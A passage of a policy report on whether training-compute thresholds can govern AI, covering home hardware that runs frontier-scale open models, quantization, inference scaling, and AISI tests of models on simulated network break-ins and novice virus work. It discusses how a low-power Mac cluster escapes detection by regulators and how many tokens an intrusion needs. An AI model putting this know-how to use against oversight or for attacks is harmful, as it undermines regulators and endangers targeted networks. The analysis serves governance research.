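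The desktop's weak point is reading the prompt. Pinggy reports a reading speed of 213.6 tokens a second for GLM-5.2, or about 17 trillion operations a second by the inference formula. An H100 can do up to 990 trillion. If a coding agent sends 60,000 tokens of code and gets 200 tokens back, the Mac needs nearly five minutes to read the code and eleven seconds to write the answer. Caching helps when the agent sends the same text again. In *Benchmarks on M3 Ultra*, a second request that reused most of a 6,800-token prompt ran about six times as fast as the first.

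The next generation speeds up prompt processing more than text generation. In August, Apple (2026) announced an M5 Ultra version with a bandwidth of 1.2 TB a second, and says it processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra. Pinggy estimates from the bandwidth that it would generate about 26 tokens a second with GLM-5.2.

### Kimi K3 on 64 accelerators or four desktops

Kimi K3 is nearly four times the size of GLM-5.2. Moonshot's model card, reproduced in Dell's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and 4-bit weights. The files take up 1.56 TB. According to the cloud company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 accelerators.

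The hardware enthusiast Alex Ziskind ran Kimi K3 on four Mac Studios connected by cables. MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that each machine had 512 GB of memory and cost about $16,000, for a total of over $60,000. The cluster generated about 14.7 tokens a second and processed input at about 238 tokens a second. It took around four hours to build a web application that a cloud service using other models finished in 15 minutes.

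Ziskind's version of the model took up 817 GB, or about 2.3 bits per parameter, compared with 1.56 TB for Moonshot's original. The model card confirms that the original's weights are 4-bit. MindStudio describes them as 8-bit, but 2.8 trillion parameters at 8 bits would take 2.8 TB. The demonstration shows that a heavily compressed Kimi K3 can run on four desktops. The original would also fit in their combined 2 TB, but would probably run more slowly because each token would require reading more data.

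Other people have run the model on far fewer than 64 accelerators:

| Hardware | Size of the weights | Writing speed, tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Nvidia B300 or 8 AMD MI355X | 1.56 TB | Not reported |
| 32 Nvidia H100, rented for $64 an hour | 1.56 TB | Not reported |
| 8 Nvidia H200 | 0.97 TB | 57 for one user, 800–900 in total for 64 |
| 4 Mac Studios | 0.82 TB | 14.7 for one user |

The setup in the first row is the easiest way to run Kimi K3, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) by vLLM, whose developers make widely used inference software. AMD (2026) confirmed that eight of its chips were enough to run the model. Hyperstack ran it on the H100s, and the H200 figures come from QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*.

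Moonshot's recommendation is meant for serving many users cheaply. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in nearly every layer and uses 16 of them on each token. With a single user, the machine fetches those 16 experts and uses each on one token. If 1,000 users are waiting for a token at the same moment, each expert processes about 18 tokens per fetch on average. The server also needs memory for all those users' texts. SGLang, another inference software project, cites about 27 KB per token on each GPU, or 27 GB for a million-token document. With 64 chips, each has to store only 14 of the experts in a layer, which leaves plenty of memory for users' texts. The chips need fast links because tokens have to travel to whichever chips hold their experts.

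Serving many users at once makes each token much cheaper. QuantTrio's eight H200s generated about 15 times as much text in total for 64 users as for one, although each user's text appeared more slowly. GLM-5.2 costs about $0.04 per million tokens on rented AMD chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X*. A $16,000 Mac generating 17.7 tokens a second continuously for three years would cost about $9.60 per million, before electricity. The real gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because SemiAnalysis also counts tokens the model reads, which are cheaper, but it is still large enough to make Macs a poor choice for a commercial service.

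A person who wants answers only for themselves can run a trillion-parameter model on a few desktop computers. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 25 tokens a second on four Macs with a combined 1.5 TB of memory. He thought the cluster made no financial sense for his own use because buying tokens from a provider was cheaper, but he saw a case for it for someone very careful about privacy. Someone hiding from a regulator would also have that reason to pay more.

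Such a cluster is also hard to detect. Weinbach's drew less than 450 watts, far too little for satellites to spot. Rahman's proposed register of people with a lot of fast AI-chip memory would miss it too, because Macs use a different kind. A regulator could extend the register to ordinary memory, but would then have to include the owners of a great many computers that have nothing to do with AI.

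### How much quality the smaller files lose

Quantizing a model to 4 bits reduces its quality only slightly, but the losses grow quickly below that. Pinggy reproduces figures for GLM-5.3 from Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of models. The third column appears to show how often the compressed model's top prediction for the next token matches the original's. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

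| Version of GLM-5.3 | Size | Same first choice | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-bit | 563 GB | 95.8% | 2.68 |
| 4-bit | 467 GB | 94.3% | 2.70 |
| 2-bit | 239 GB | 78.5% | 3.74 |
| 1-bit | 217 GB | 72.6% | 4.61 |

Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 5 saves 95 GB and barely changes the model's perplexity, but going from 4 bits to 2 raises perplexity by 39%. These bit counts are approximate, since the file labelled "1-bit" averages more than 2 bits per parameter.

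These measures don't reliably predict how well a model does real tasks. In *GLM 5.2 Alis MLX Dynamic 3.5bpw*, a 3.5-bit version of GLM-5.2 beats a 2.56-bit one on two common-sense tests, by 3 and 6 percentage points, but loses to it on a third. Harder tasks can also expose weaknesses that averages hide. *Benchmarks on M3 Ultra* compared two 4-bit versions of GLM-5.2 on a private set of coding tasks. They did equally well on most of them, but one solved 20 of the 23 hardest and the other solved 22. This suggests that how carefully a model is compressed can matter as well as the number of bits, though with only 23 tasks the difference could easily be chance.

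Kimi K3 has less room for compression because its weights are already at 4 bits. Moonshot simulated this format during fine-tuning, so people who download the 1.56 TB files get the model at full quality. For *Kimi-K3-NVFP4* (2026), NVIDIA converted those weights to another 4-bit format and reduced parts of the attention layers from 16 bits to 8. Scores on six benchmarks changed by less than one percentage point.

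Ziskind's version, at about 2.3 bits, is in the range where quality suffers. QuantTrio's is only slightly larger, and its developers report no benchmark results for it. They did measure how far the compressed weights are from the originals, and on their scale the error is 0.04 at 4 bits, 0.18 at 3 and 0.45 at 2. Most of the model's layers store their experts at 2 bits. MindStudio says that the web application Ziskind's cluster produced was comparable to the cloud service's, but one application is weak evidence. Someone who wants Kimi K3's published level of performance should plan for all 1.56 TB.

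### Running a model from disk

A model can also run on a machine that doesn't have enough memory for it. The machine keeps most of the weights on its solid-state drive and loads the experts it needs for each token, but drives are much slower than memory. The fastest drives read about 28 GB a second, according to Pinggy, compared with 1,200 GB a second for the memory of an M5 Ultra.

Willison (2026) collected several experiments from March. One person ran Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, at about 1.7 tokens a second on a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Another ran a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. A drive reading 5 GB a second would need more than three seconds to load them, so many must already have been in the laptop's memory.

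*Waste engine* describes software for running the whole of Kimi K3 on a laptop. 0dev's *running the 2 8t parameter kimi k3 model on a macbook pro* reports that a similar program runs at between one token a second and one a minute, depending on the drives. The site is obscure, but the range is plausible for a model this large.

At 1.7 tokens a second, disk streaming takes about ten minutes to produce a 1,000-token answer and over 16 hours to produce a 100,000-token chain of reasoning. At a constant speed, GLM-5.2 on the M3 Ultra would take about a minute for the answer and an hour and a half for the reasoning, though it would slow somewhat as the text grew. Disk streaming is useless for conversation and nearly useless for a coding agent, which has to read long files repeatedly. It is good enough for someone who can ask a hard question in the evening and read the answer the next day, and it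 needs only an ordinary high-end laptop, which no regulator could sensibly register.

### How far a single consumer GPU lags behind

People can also wait for a smaller model that performs as well as a current frontier model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run open models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Epoch warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

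Small models have kept improving since then. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) looked for the highest-scoring open model that would run at a usable speed on the best MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. On a later version of the same index, the top score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026, when the best model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compressed to 81 GB. Qwen3.6 27B takes up only 15 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit on Epoch's gaming GPU with memory left over. It scored 46, which is 13 points higher than the best model for the laptop in October 2025, even though the laptop has several times as much memory as the GPU.

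The article's claim that local intelligence doubles every 10.7 months is dubious, because a model that scores 40 isn't twice as intelligent as one that scores 20. The scores also come from uncompressed models on servers, and the article expects 4-bit versions of models like Qwen3.6 27B to score one to three points lower. The article doesn't include closed models, so it can't show whether the lag Epoch reported has changed. If it hasn't, a gaming GPU in December 2026 could run models about as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. A small model will probably still know fewer facts than a large one with the same score, as DeepSeek-AI found when it compared V4-Flash with V4-Pro.

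### Prices and the memory shortage of 2026

The table gives prices for machines that people can own privately, along with what they can run at a reasonable speed.

| Machine | Price | What it can run |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU (RTX 5090) | Under $2,500 in 2025 | Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits |
| Mac Studio M5 Ultra, 256 GB | $9,499 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 4 bits |
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | About $16,000 | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits |
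| Four of those Macs | Over $60,000 | Kimi K3 at about 2.3 bits |
| Server with 8 H100s | $200,000–400,000 | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, much faster |

In 2026, buyers who could afford the hardware couldn't always get it. AI companies were buying so much memory for their servers that little was left for other computers. According to headlines listed in MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Chip Coming to Mac Studio in 2026*, Apple stopped offering the Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory in March. By early April, buyers of many versions with extra memory faced a wait of four to five months, and a few days later Apple stopped taking orders for those with 128 or 256 GB.

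Apple brought back the 512 GB memory option with the M5 Ultra and promised it for late October, but had not set a price by the start of September. Going from 96 to 256 GB adds $4,000, or $25 per gigabyte. At that rate, the 512 GB version would cost about $15,900, most of it for memory.

The memory shortage probably kept some people from running large models at home, which the training-only regime would not do. But the shortage was a side effect of demand from data centres, and it will ease if manufacturers build more factories or that demand falls. The regime would let manufacturers make as much memory for inference machines as they could sell. Machines that people already own keep working, and each new generation of models makes them more useful.

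Renting gets around the shortage. Hyperstack charges $64 an hour for 32 H100s, which can run the original Kimi K3. At that price, the cost of Ziskind's cluster would pay for about 39 days. But the cloud company knows who is paying, which is a drawback for someone with something to hide.

### Whether analog in-memory chips would change this

Analog in-memory chips avoid the bandwidth limit because they perform calculations in the same memory that stores the model's weights. They are also poorly suited to training, so a regime that controls only training would have little reason to restrict them. If these chips could hold a frontier model, people could run the model cheaply almost anywhere.

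Chips that keep a model's weights in their own cells are currently far too small for a frontier-scale model, because all the weights must fit, including those of experts not in use. The number of chips needed is the model's parameter count divided by the number of parameters each chip can hold. The table includes Taalas' hard-wired HC1 for comparison.

| Chip | Weights it holds | Chips for GLM-5.2 | Chips for Kimi K3 |
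|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's 64-core phase-change chip (2023) | 4.2 million | 177,000 | 668,000 |
| Mythic M1076, which uses flash memory | 80 million | 9,300 | 35,000 |
| Taalas HC1, hard-wired | 8 billion | 93 | 350 |

IBM's chip is a research device not designed for models this large, but even Mythic's commercial chip would have to hold over a hundred times as much to match the HC1. A large system would need more chips than the table suggests, because it also needs chips for attention and for passing data around. Mixture-of-experts models are also a poor match for this hardware. GLM-5.2 uses about 5% of its weights on each token and Kimi K3 less than 4%, so nearly all of those thousands of chips would be idle at any moment.

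Some in-memory designs load weights from separate memory chips as needed. That removes the capacity problem, but the transfer then limits speed, much as it does on a Mac.

Chips that calculate inside their memory cells could hold much more data than they do now. A single flash chip for ordinary data storage already holds a trillion bits or more, so the cells themselves don't keep capacity small. The difficulty is calculating accurately with cells packed that tightly. Unless somebody solves this, the cheap hardware most likely to run a frontier-scale model at home is an ordinary computer with a lot of memory, which companies already sell.

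## Capability gained by spending more compute on each answer

The same weights perform better or worse depending on how much computation goes into each task, and none of that computation counts towards the training total. This is a problem for training thresholds, which rest partly on the first half of premise 4, that training settles what a model can do. It has mattered much more since late 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers.

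### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and agent loops

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is, so it has to write more to use more compute on a hard problem. If it works through intermediate steps before answering, each step becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next, so it can build on earlier results, notice a mistake and try another approach. Early language models gained little from this. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, credit reinforcement learning with making newer models much better at reasoning this way. According to Ruiloba Portilla, a model without such reasoning would need ten times the training compute to do as well on some mathematics and science tests.

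Another method is to run the model many times on the same problem. The attempts differ because the software picks each token partly at random. The software can then choose an answer by majority vote, which picks the most common final answer, or use a checker to score the attempts and keep the best one. The checker might be a set of tests for a computer program or a second model acting as a judge. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, call longer reasoning sequential scaling and repeated attempts parallel scaling.

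Agents work in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command, and the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop repeats until the model finishes the task or uses up its budget. When the text grows too long, the software can replace the older part with a summary. One task can involve hundreds of calls to the model, each with its own reasoning.

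### Why repeated attempts need a reliable check

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 2% of attempts.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one right answer | Wrong answers to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 10 | 18% | 10 |
| 100 | 87% | 98 |
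| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 980 |

If a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts, a hundred attempts use a hundred times as much compute and have an 87% chance of including a right answer, but someone still has to find it among the wrong ones. Picking at random brings the success rate back to 2%. With a test that only a correct program can pass, the user gets the full 87%. A slightly unreliable checker is much less useful. If it passed every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, it would pass about five wrong answers for every two right ones. Voting doesn't help if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it finds the right answer, because more attempts then make that mistake more likely to win the vote.

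The formula also overestimates how much of a whole set of problems a model will solve, since the model may have no chance on some of them. If it solves half the problems in 4% of attempts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 2%. But a hundred attempts per problem would solve only 49% of the set, and further attempts could not raise that above 50%.

### Ord's argument

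The philosopher Toby Ord set out what this could mean for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and later revised the argument. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes two ways developers could use the extra compute. Using it at deployment, to answer users, makes training compute a weaker guide to what a model can do, so training thresholds become somewhat less meaningful. Developers could also use it inside the laboratory to make better training data, which would change training itself.

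Ord gives the example of a deployed model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. This roughly fits a rule of thumb from an earlier version of his work, in which each tenfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Four tenfold increases in inference are then equivalent to 2.8 in pre-training, close to the three in his example.

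Someone who needs only a few answers can lengthen them greatly and still use far less compute than pre-training did. Lengthening a 1,000-token answer from GLM-5 by a factor of 10,000 produces 10 million tokens and takes about 8 × 10^17 FLOP by the inference formula. The developer could produce more than eight million such answers before inference had used as much compute as pre-training. Increasing the training compute a thousandfold would require building a different model at enormous cost. Ord therefore expects the first threat to thresholds to come from people who spend a great deal on a few important tasks.

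He doesn't conclude that regulators should give up on thresholds. With current methods, more inference often stops helping at some point, and getting past that plateau takes substantial research. Models trained with a lot of compute can also reason for longer, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold. His earlier version said inference scaling threatened to break the whole approach, but the revised one says only that it complicates matters.

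### The exchange rate between training and inference

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute. It uses evidence from five techniques, including repeated attempts at coding problems and search in the board game Hex. Its estimates, relative to models such as GPT-4, depend on the task.

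| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts or very narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

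Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 generally takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson had seen the savings in the last row only in coding and formal mathematical proofs, where a computer can check each attempt. Ord's example cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000 with 10,000 times as much inference, a better trade-off than they found even for those tasks. Villalobos and Atkinson also expected combinations of techniques to reduce training compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000, because methods that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

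These estimates predate reasoning models. Ruiloba Portilla revisited the question in August 2026 with public results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and records how many tokens they write. He mainly used four tests, covering graduate-level science, competition mathematics, expert knowledge and reasoning over long documents. For each test, he sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to repeat the analysis among models trained with similar amounts of compute.

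In every half-year of releases he examined, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and their scores usually levelled off at a higher token count. Models with more training compute also tended to score higher at any given number of tokens.

Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA, the science test, while those trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but his token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

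Tokens are only a rough measure of compute, because a larger model does more arithmetic for each one. If a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many active parameters, as under the usual recipe for efficient training, then a smaller model that uses 14 times as many tokens uses less than five times as many FLOP. Replacing training with inference may therefore take less compute than one would estimate from token counts alone.

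This evidence is observational. The models come from different companies and dates, and differ in data, design and post-training as well as training compute. A newer model may need fewer tokens because its developers have learned better methods. Training compute is only an estimate for most closed models. The results are for single runs, so they don't show what repeated attempts with a checker could achieve.

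OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released together, make a fairer comparison. The larger one scored higher throughout, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely between tests. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer service, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla found that harder tests tended to favour the larger model. If this holds generally, then on the hardest tasks, which matter most to a regulator, longer answers are a poor substitute for training. But this evidence comes from one pair of models, and he calculated the gains from just two reasoning settings for each.

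### Whether a model below the threshold can match one above it

Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, that a developer can reach frontier capability without the extra scrutiny by combining a training run below the legal threshold with extended inference. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched the performance OpenAI reported for o1 with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold.

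This shows that a model below the threshold can reach the level of a leading one, but not that inference was the cause. Both R1 and o1 reason at length, so comparing them doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes. DeepSeek also released R1 after o1, and better training methods may have reduced the compute needed by then. Goemans and colleagues give a more direct example, in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also describe a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that matched o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, by repeatedly generating answers and combining them into better ones.

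Ruiloba Portilla's figures suggest that a developer just below a training threshold could make up the difference with a little more inference compute. Suppose a developer stops at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold. At an exchange rate of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of training compute, the model would need only two to three times as many tokens to match one trained at exactly 10^25, an increase many users would hardly notice. This estimate applies a rate from one score on one test to other cases, but the rate would have to be badly wrong for such a small gap to be expensive to close.

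The argument is much weaker for large gaps in training compute. At the same rates, a 10^24 FLOP model would need between about 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens to match a 10^27 FLOP model, and it would probably reach a plateau first. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise limits the trade-off, often to a few orders of magnitude. Inference compute therefore makes a training threshold less precise, but not meaningless. A regulator that wants to catch everything as capable as a 10^25 FLOP model has to set the threshold well below 10^25, which brings in many more models.

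### Long tasks and large token budgets

Ruiloba Portilla's main analysis uses questions with a single answer, but many dangerous uses, such as breaking into a computer network, take many steps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested longer tasks as well. They gave up to 12 models far more tokens than usual on seven benchmarks, counting both what a model read and what it wrote. On five of the benchmarks, models could submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs they were told whether each answer was right.

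| Benchmark | Increase from the usual budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Models still improving at the largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | Some |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
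| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |

The remaining two benchmarks tested hacking. On the first, a set of short challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as still improving if, at its current rate, a tenfold increase in tokens would add at least one percentage point. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

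AISI reports that each doubling of the token budget on its hacking tasks adds about the same number of percentage points to a model's score, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens helps only about as much as going from 1 to 2 million. The gain per token shrinks, but performance does not plateau. An earlier AISI study of two simulated attacks found gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens, which required no particular skill from the person running the model.

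Longer tasks also take more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours of human work to about 14. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

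Capability gained by using more compute on each answer is a problem for a training trigger, which relies on tests before release to show how dangerous a model is. A model may pass a test with a small compute budget but become dangerous when someone uses twenty times as much compute. Caparelli Piochi makes the same criticism of tests at fixed budgets and wants developers to test at the largest budget they will offer. Nobody sets such a maximum for models with published weights.

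The large gains depend partly on how easily a model can tell whether it has succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but by only 9 when it wasn't. Even the 9-point gain is overstated, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. An intruder can see whether a break-in has worked, but someone trying to design a pathogen would have to wait for laboratory results, so extra tokens may help much less there, though McFadyen and colleagues didn't test that.

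### Generating, selecting and retraining

In Ord's other branch, the developer uses the extra inference to train a better model. The process is a loop:

1. Generate: the current model spends a lot of compute on each of many problems, through long reasoning or repeated attempts.
2. Select: a checker keeps the best answers.
3. Retrain: the developer trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, without the extra compute.
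4. The new model takes the place of the old one, and the loop starts again.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind, learned this way. It started with an untrained network. The program played 25,000 games against itself, examining many possible continuations before each move, and the developers then trained the network to predict the moves this search had found. The improved network guided a better search, which produced better moves to train on. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion Lee Sedol.

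AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating in Go levelled off at 5,185 after 40 days of training. The best human players were rated in the low 3,000s. Without search, the finished network still rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Training had put much of the ability that once needed search into the weights, although search still added over 2,000 points.

The loop is harder to apply to language models than to Go, which has exact rules and a clear winner in every game. Mathematics and programming come closest, since a computer can check a proof or run a program. For an essay, the developer would have to rely on another model's judgement, and the new model would learn from any mistakes in it. Ord also warns that the loop might level off quickly or need ever larger models, and wrote in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company make it work for language models. Reinforcement learning is closely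 related, however, since the model also learns from its own successful attempts.

Ruiloba Portilla's evidence for the loop is indirect. The trend towards smaller models trained on more text makes it cheaper to generate training data. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis index falls about 73-fold a year, but this figure is very uncertain because other ways of averaging the same data give anything from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. Cheaper generation makes the loop more practical, but companies also want it for serving customers, so it doesn't show that anyone is running the loop.

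Like reinforcement learning, the loop would use a lot of compute outside a training cluster. Suppose the model makes 100 equally long attempts at each problem and the developer trains on only the best one. About 97% of the arithmetic is then inference, by the formulas given earlier, even before counting the compute used to check the attempts. An authority that monitored only training clusters would observe the other 3%.

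Ord worries more about secrecy. The EU's duties apply when a company puts a model on the market, so a company could improve its best model through many rounds of the loop without outsiders knowing how far it had got. A training-only regime could do better if its inspectors visited the cluster during each round of retraining, but they would still have trouble judging the result from the small amount of compute involved.

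### The advantage of large inference hardware

Extra inference weakens the link between training compute and capability, but it also favors whoever has the most hardware for running models. If each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Ord thinks inference scaling therefore makes stolen weights less valuable to someone who wants to run a large service, because the thief still has to supply the compute for every answer. Inference scaling increases the danger from someone who needs only a few answers, such as instructions for a chemical weapon, because more models can reach the necessary level. Long agent tasks are less convenient for such a person, since a task of 50 million tokens could occupy a desktop computer for days or weeks.

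It is less clear whether extra inference compute helps followers catch up with the leading models. Goemans and colleagues expect it to narrow the gap between open and closed models, and it does if only the follower uses more. But AISI found that newer models generally gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the gap can widen when both sides use a lot. The leading companies have both the newest models and the most chips. Villalobos and Atkinson predicted in 2023 that companies would sell versions tuned to be cheap to run, while keeping more capable uses that need more compute for themselves or a few customers.

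The advantage may not last long for any particular capability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord's work on inference costs, points out that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly, even though users pay for inference every time. A task that needs a data centre this year may need only a few servers in a year or two. The best performance at any moment will still depend on running the newest models for a long time on many chips, which a training-only regime does not control.

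## What can be done with stolen or published weights on little hardware

A few desktop computers can run a frontier-scale model, but only slowly and for very few people at a time. Whether that makes the model less dangerous, as premise 5 assumes, depends on how many tokens a harmful use needs. Someone seeking expert advice may need only a few good answers. An agent has to work for a long time to break into a large computer network, and mass persuasion and automated AI research require many copies of a model running at once.

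### How far 14.7 tokens a second goes

The four connected Mac Studios that ran a compressed Kimi K3 read 238 tokens a second and wrote 14.7, or about 1.27 million written tokens a day. The table shows how long they would need for various numbers of tokens. Nobody has published the exact mix of reading and writing for these tasks, so the third column of times assumes that the model writes one token in ten.

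| Use | Tokens | Reading only | Writing only | Writing one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual budget for a test of medical conversations | 16,000 | 1 minute | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Heaviest user in an eight-week laboratory trial | 1.4 million | 1.6 hours | 26 hours | 4 hours |
| AISI's small budget for one hacking task | 2.5 million | 3 hours | 2 days | 7 hours |
| AISI's large budget for one hacking task | 50 million | 2.4 days | 39 days | 6 days |
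| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | 100 million | 5 days | 79 days | 12 days |
| A million conversations of 5,000 tokens each | 5 billion | 8 months | 10.8 years | 20 months |

AISI's budgets count everything the model reads and writes, including repeated text, which the Macs could process much faster with caching. If 85% of the tokens in the simulated attack were cached and took no time, the attack would take about 8 days instead of 12. But the Macs slow down as the text gets longer, so these times are rough.

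### Advice to one person

Advice takes so few tokens that slow hardware would hardly hinder someone planning a serious crime. All six models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on medical conversations stopped improving within 16,000 tokens, which the Macs could generate in 18 minutes.

It is less clear how much the advice helps. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

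Of the 77 people with access to models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without access (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and more of them reached almost every intermediate step. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them. The trial is decent evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

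Computing power doesn't seem to have held these novices back. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, an amount the Macs could generate in a little over a day. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Much of what they lacked was practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

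AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is less reassuring. It reports that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with a group with only the internet. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain much of the difference from the trial. But AISI also says that in its internal studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures for those studies, so they are hard to compare with the trial.

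The trial also tested models that are now well behind the frontier. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have since overtaken GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model that participants used. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

### A long break-in

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview finished 3 times out of 10 and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished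 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which involves industrial control systems, in 3 of 10.

Both simulations are easier than attacking a well-run company because the model starts with access to the network, faces no defenders, and can set off alarms without consequences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but doesn't claim that it could get into well-defended ones.

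If each attempt by a model on the Macs used the full budget and took 12 days, and 3 in 10 succeeded, the model would need about 41 days on average for one success. That may be acceptable to someone with a single target and no deadline. It is a serious handicap against a company that watches its network, because the defenders have more time to notice a slow intruder.

The number of tokens an attack needs is also likely to fall. AISI estimates that six of its hacking tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each, or about 7 hours on the Macs. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally use fewer output tokens on the hacking challenges they can solve. Better agent software also reduces the number of tokens needed. On one set of hacking tasks, AISI's improved software reached a 25% success rate with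 about 13% of the tokens its ordinary software needed. If the same reduction applied to The Last Ones, a 12-day attempt would take less than two days, though AISI hasn't tested that.

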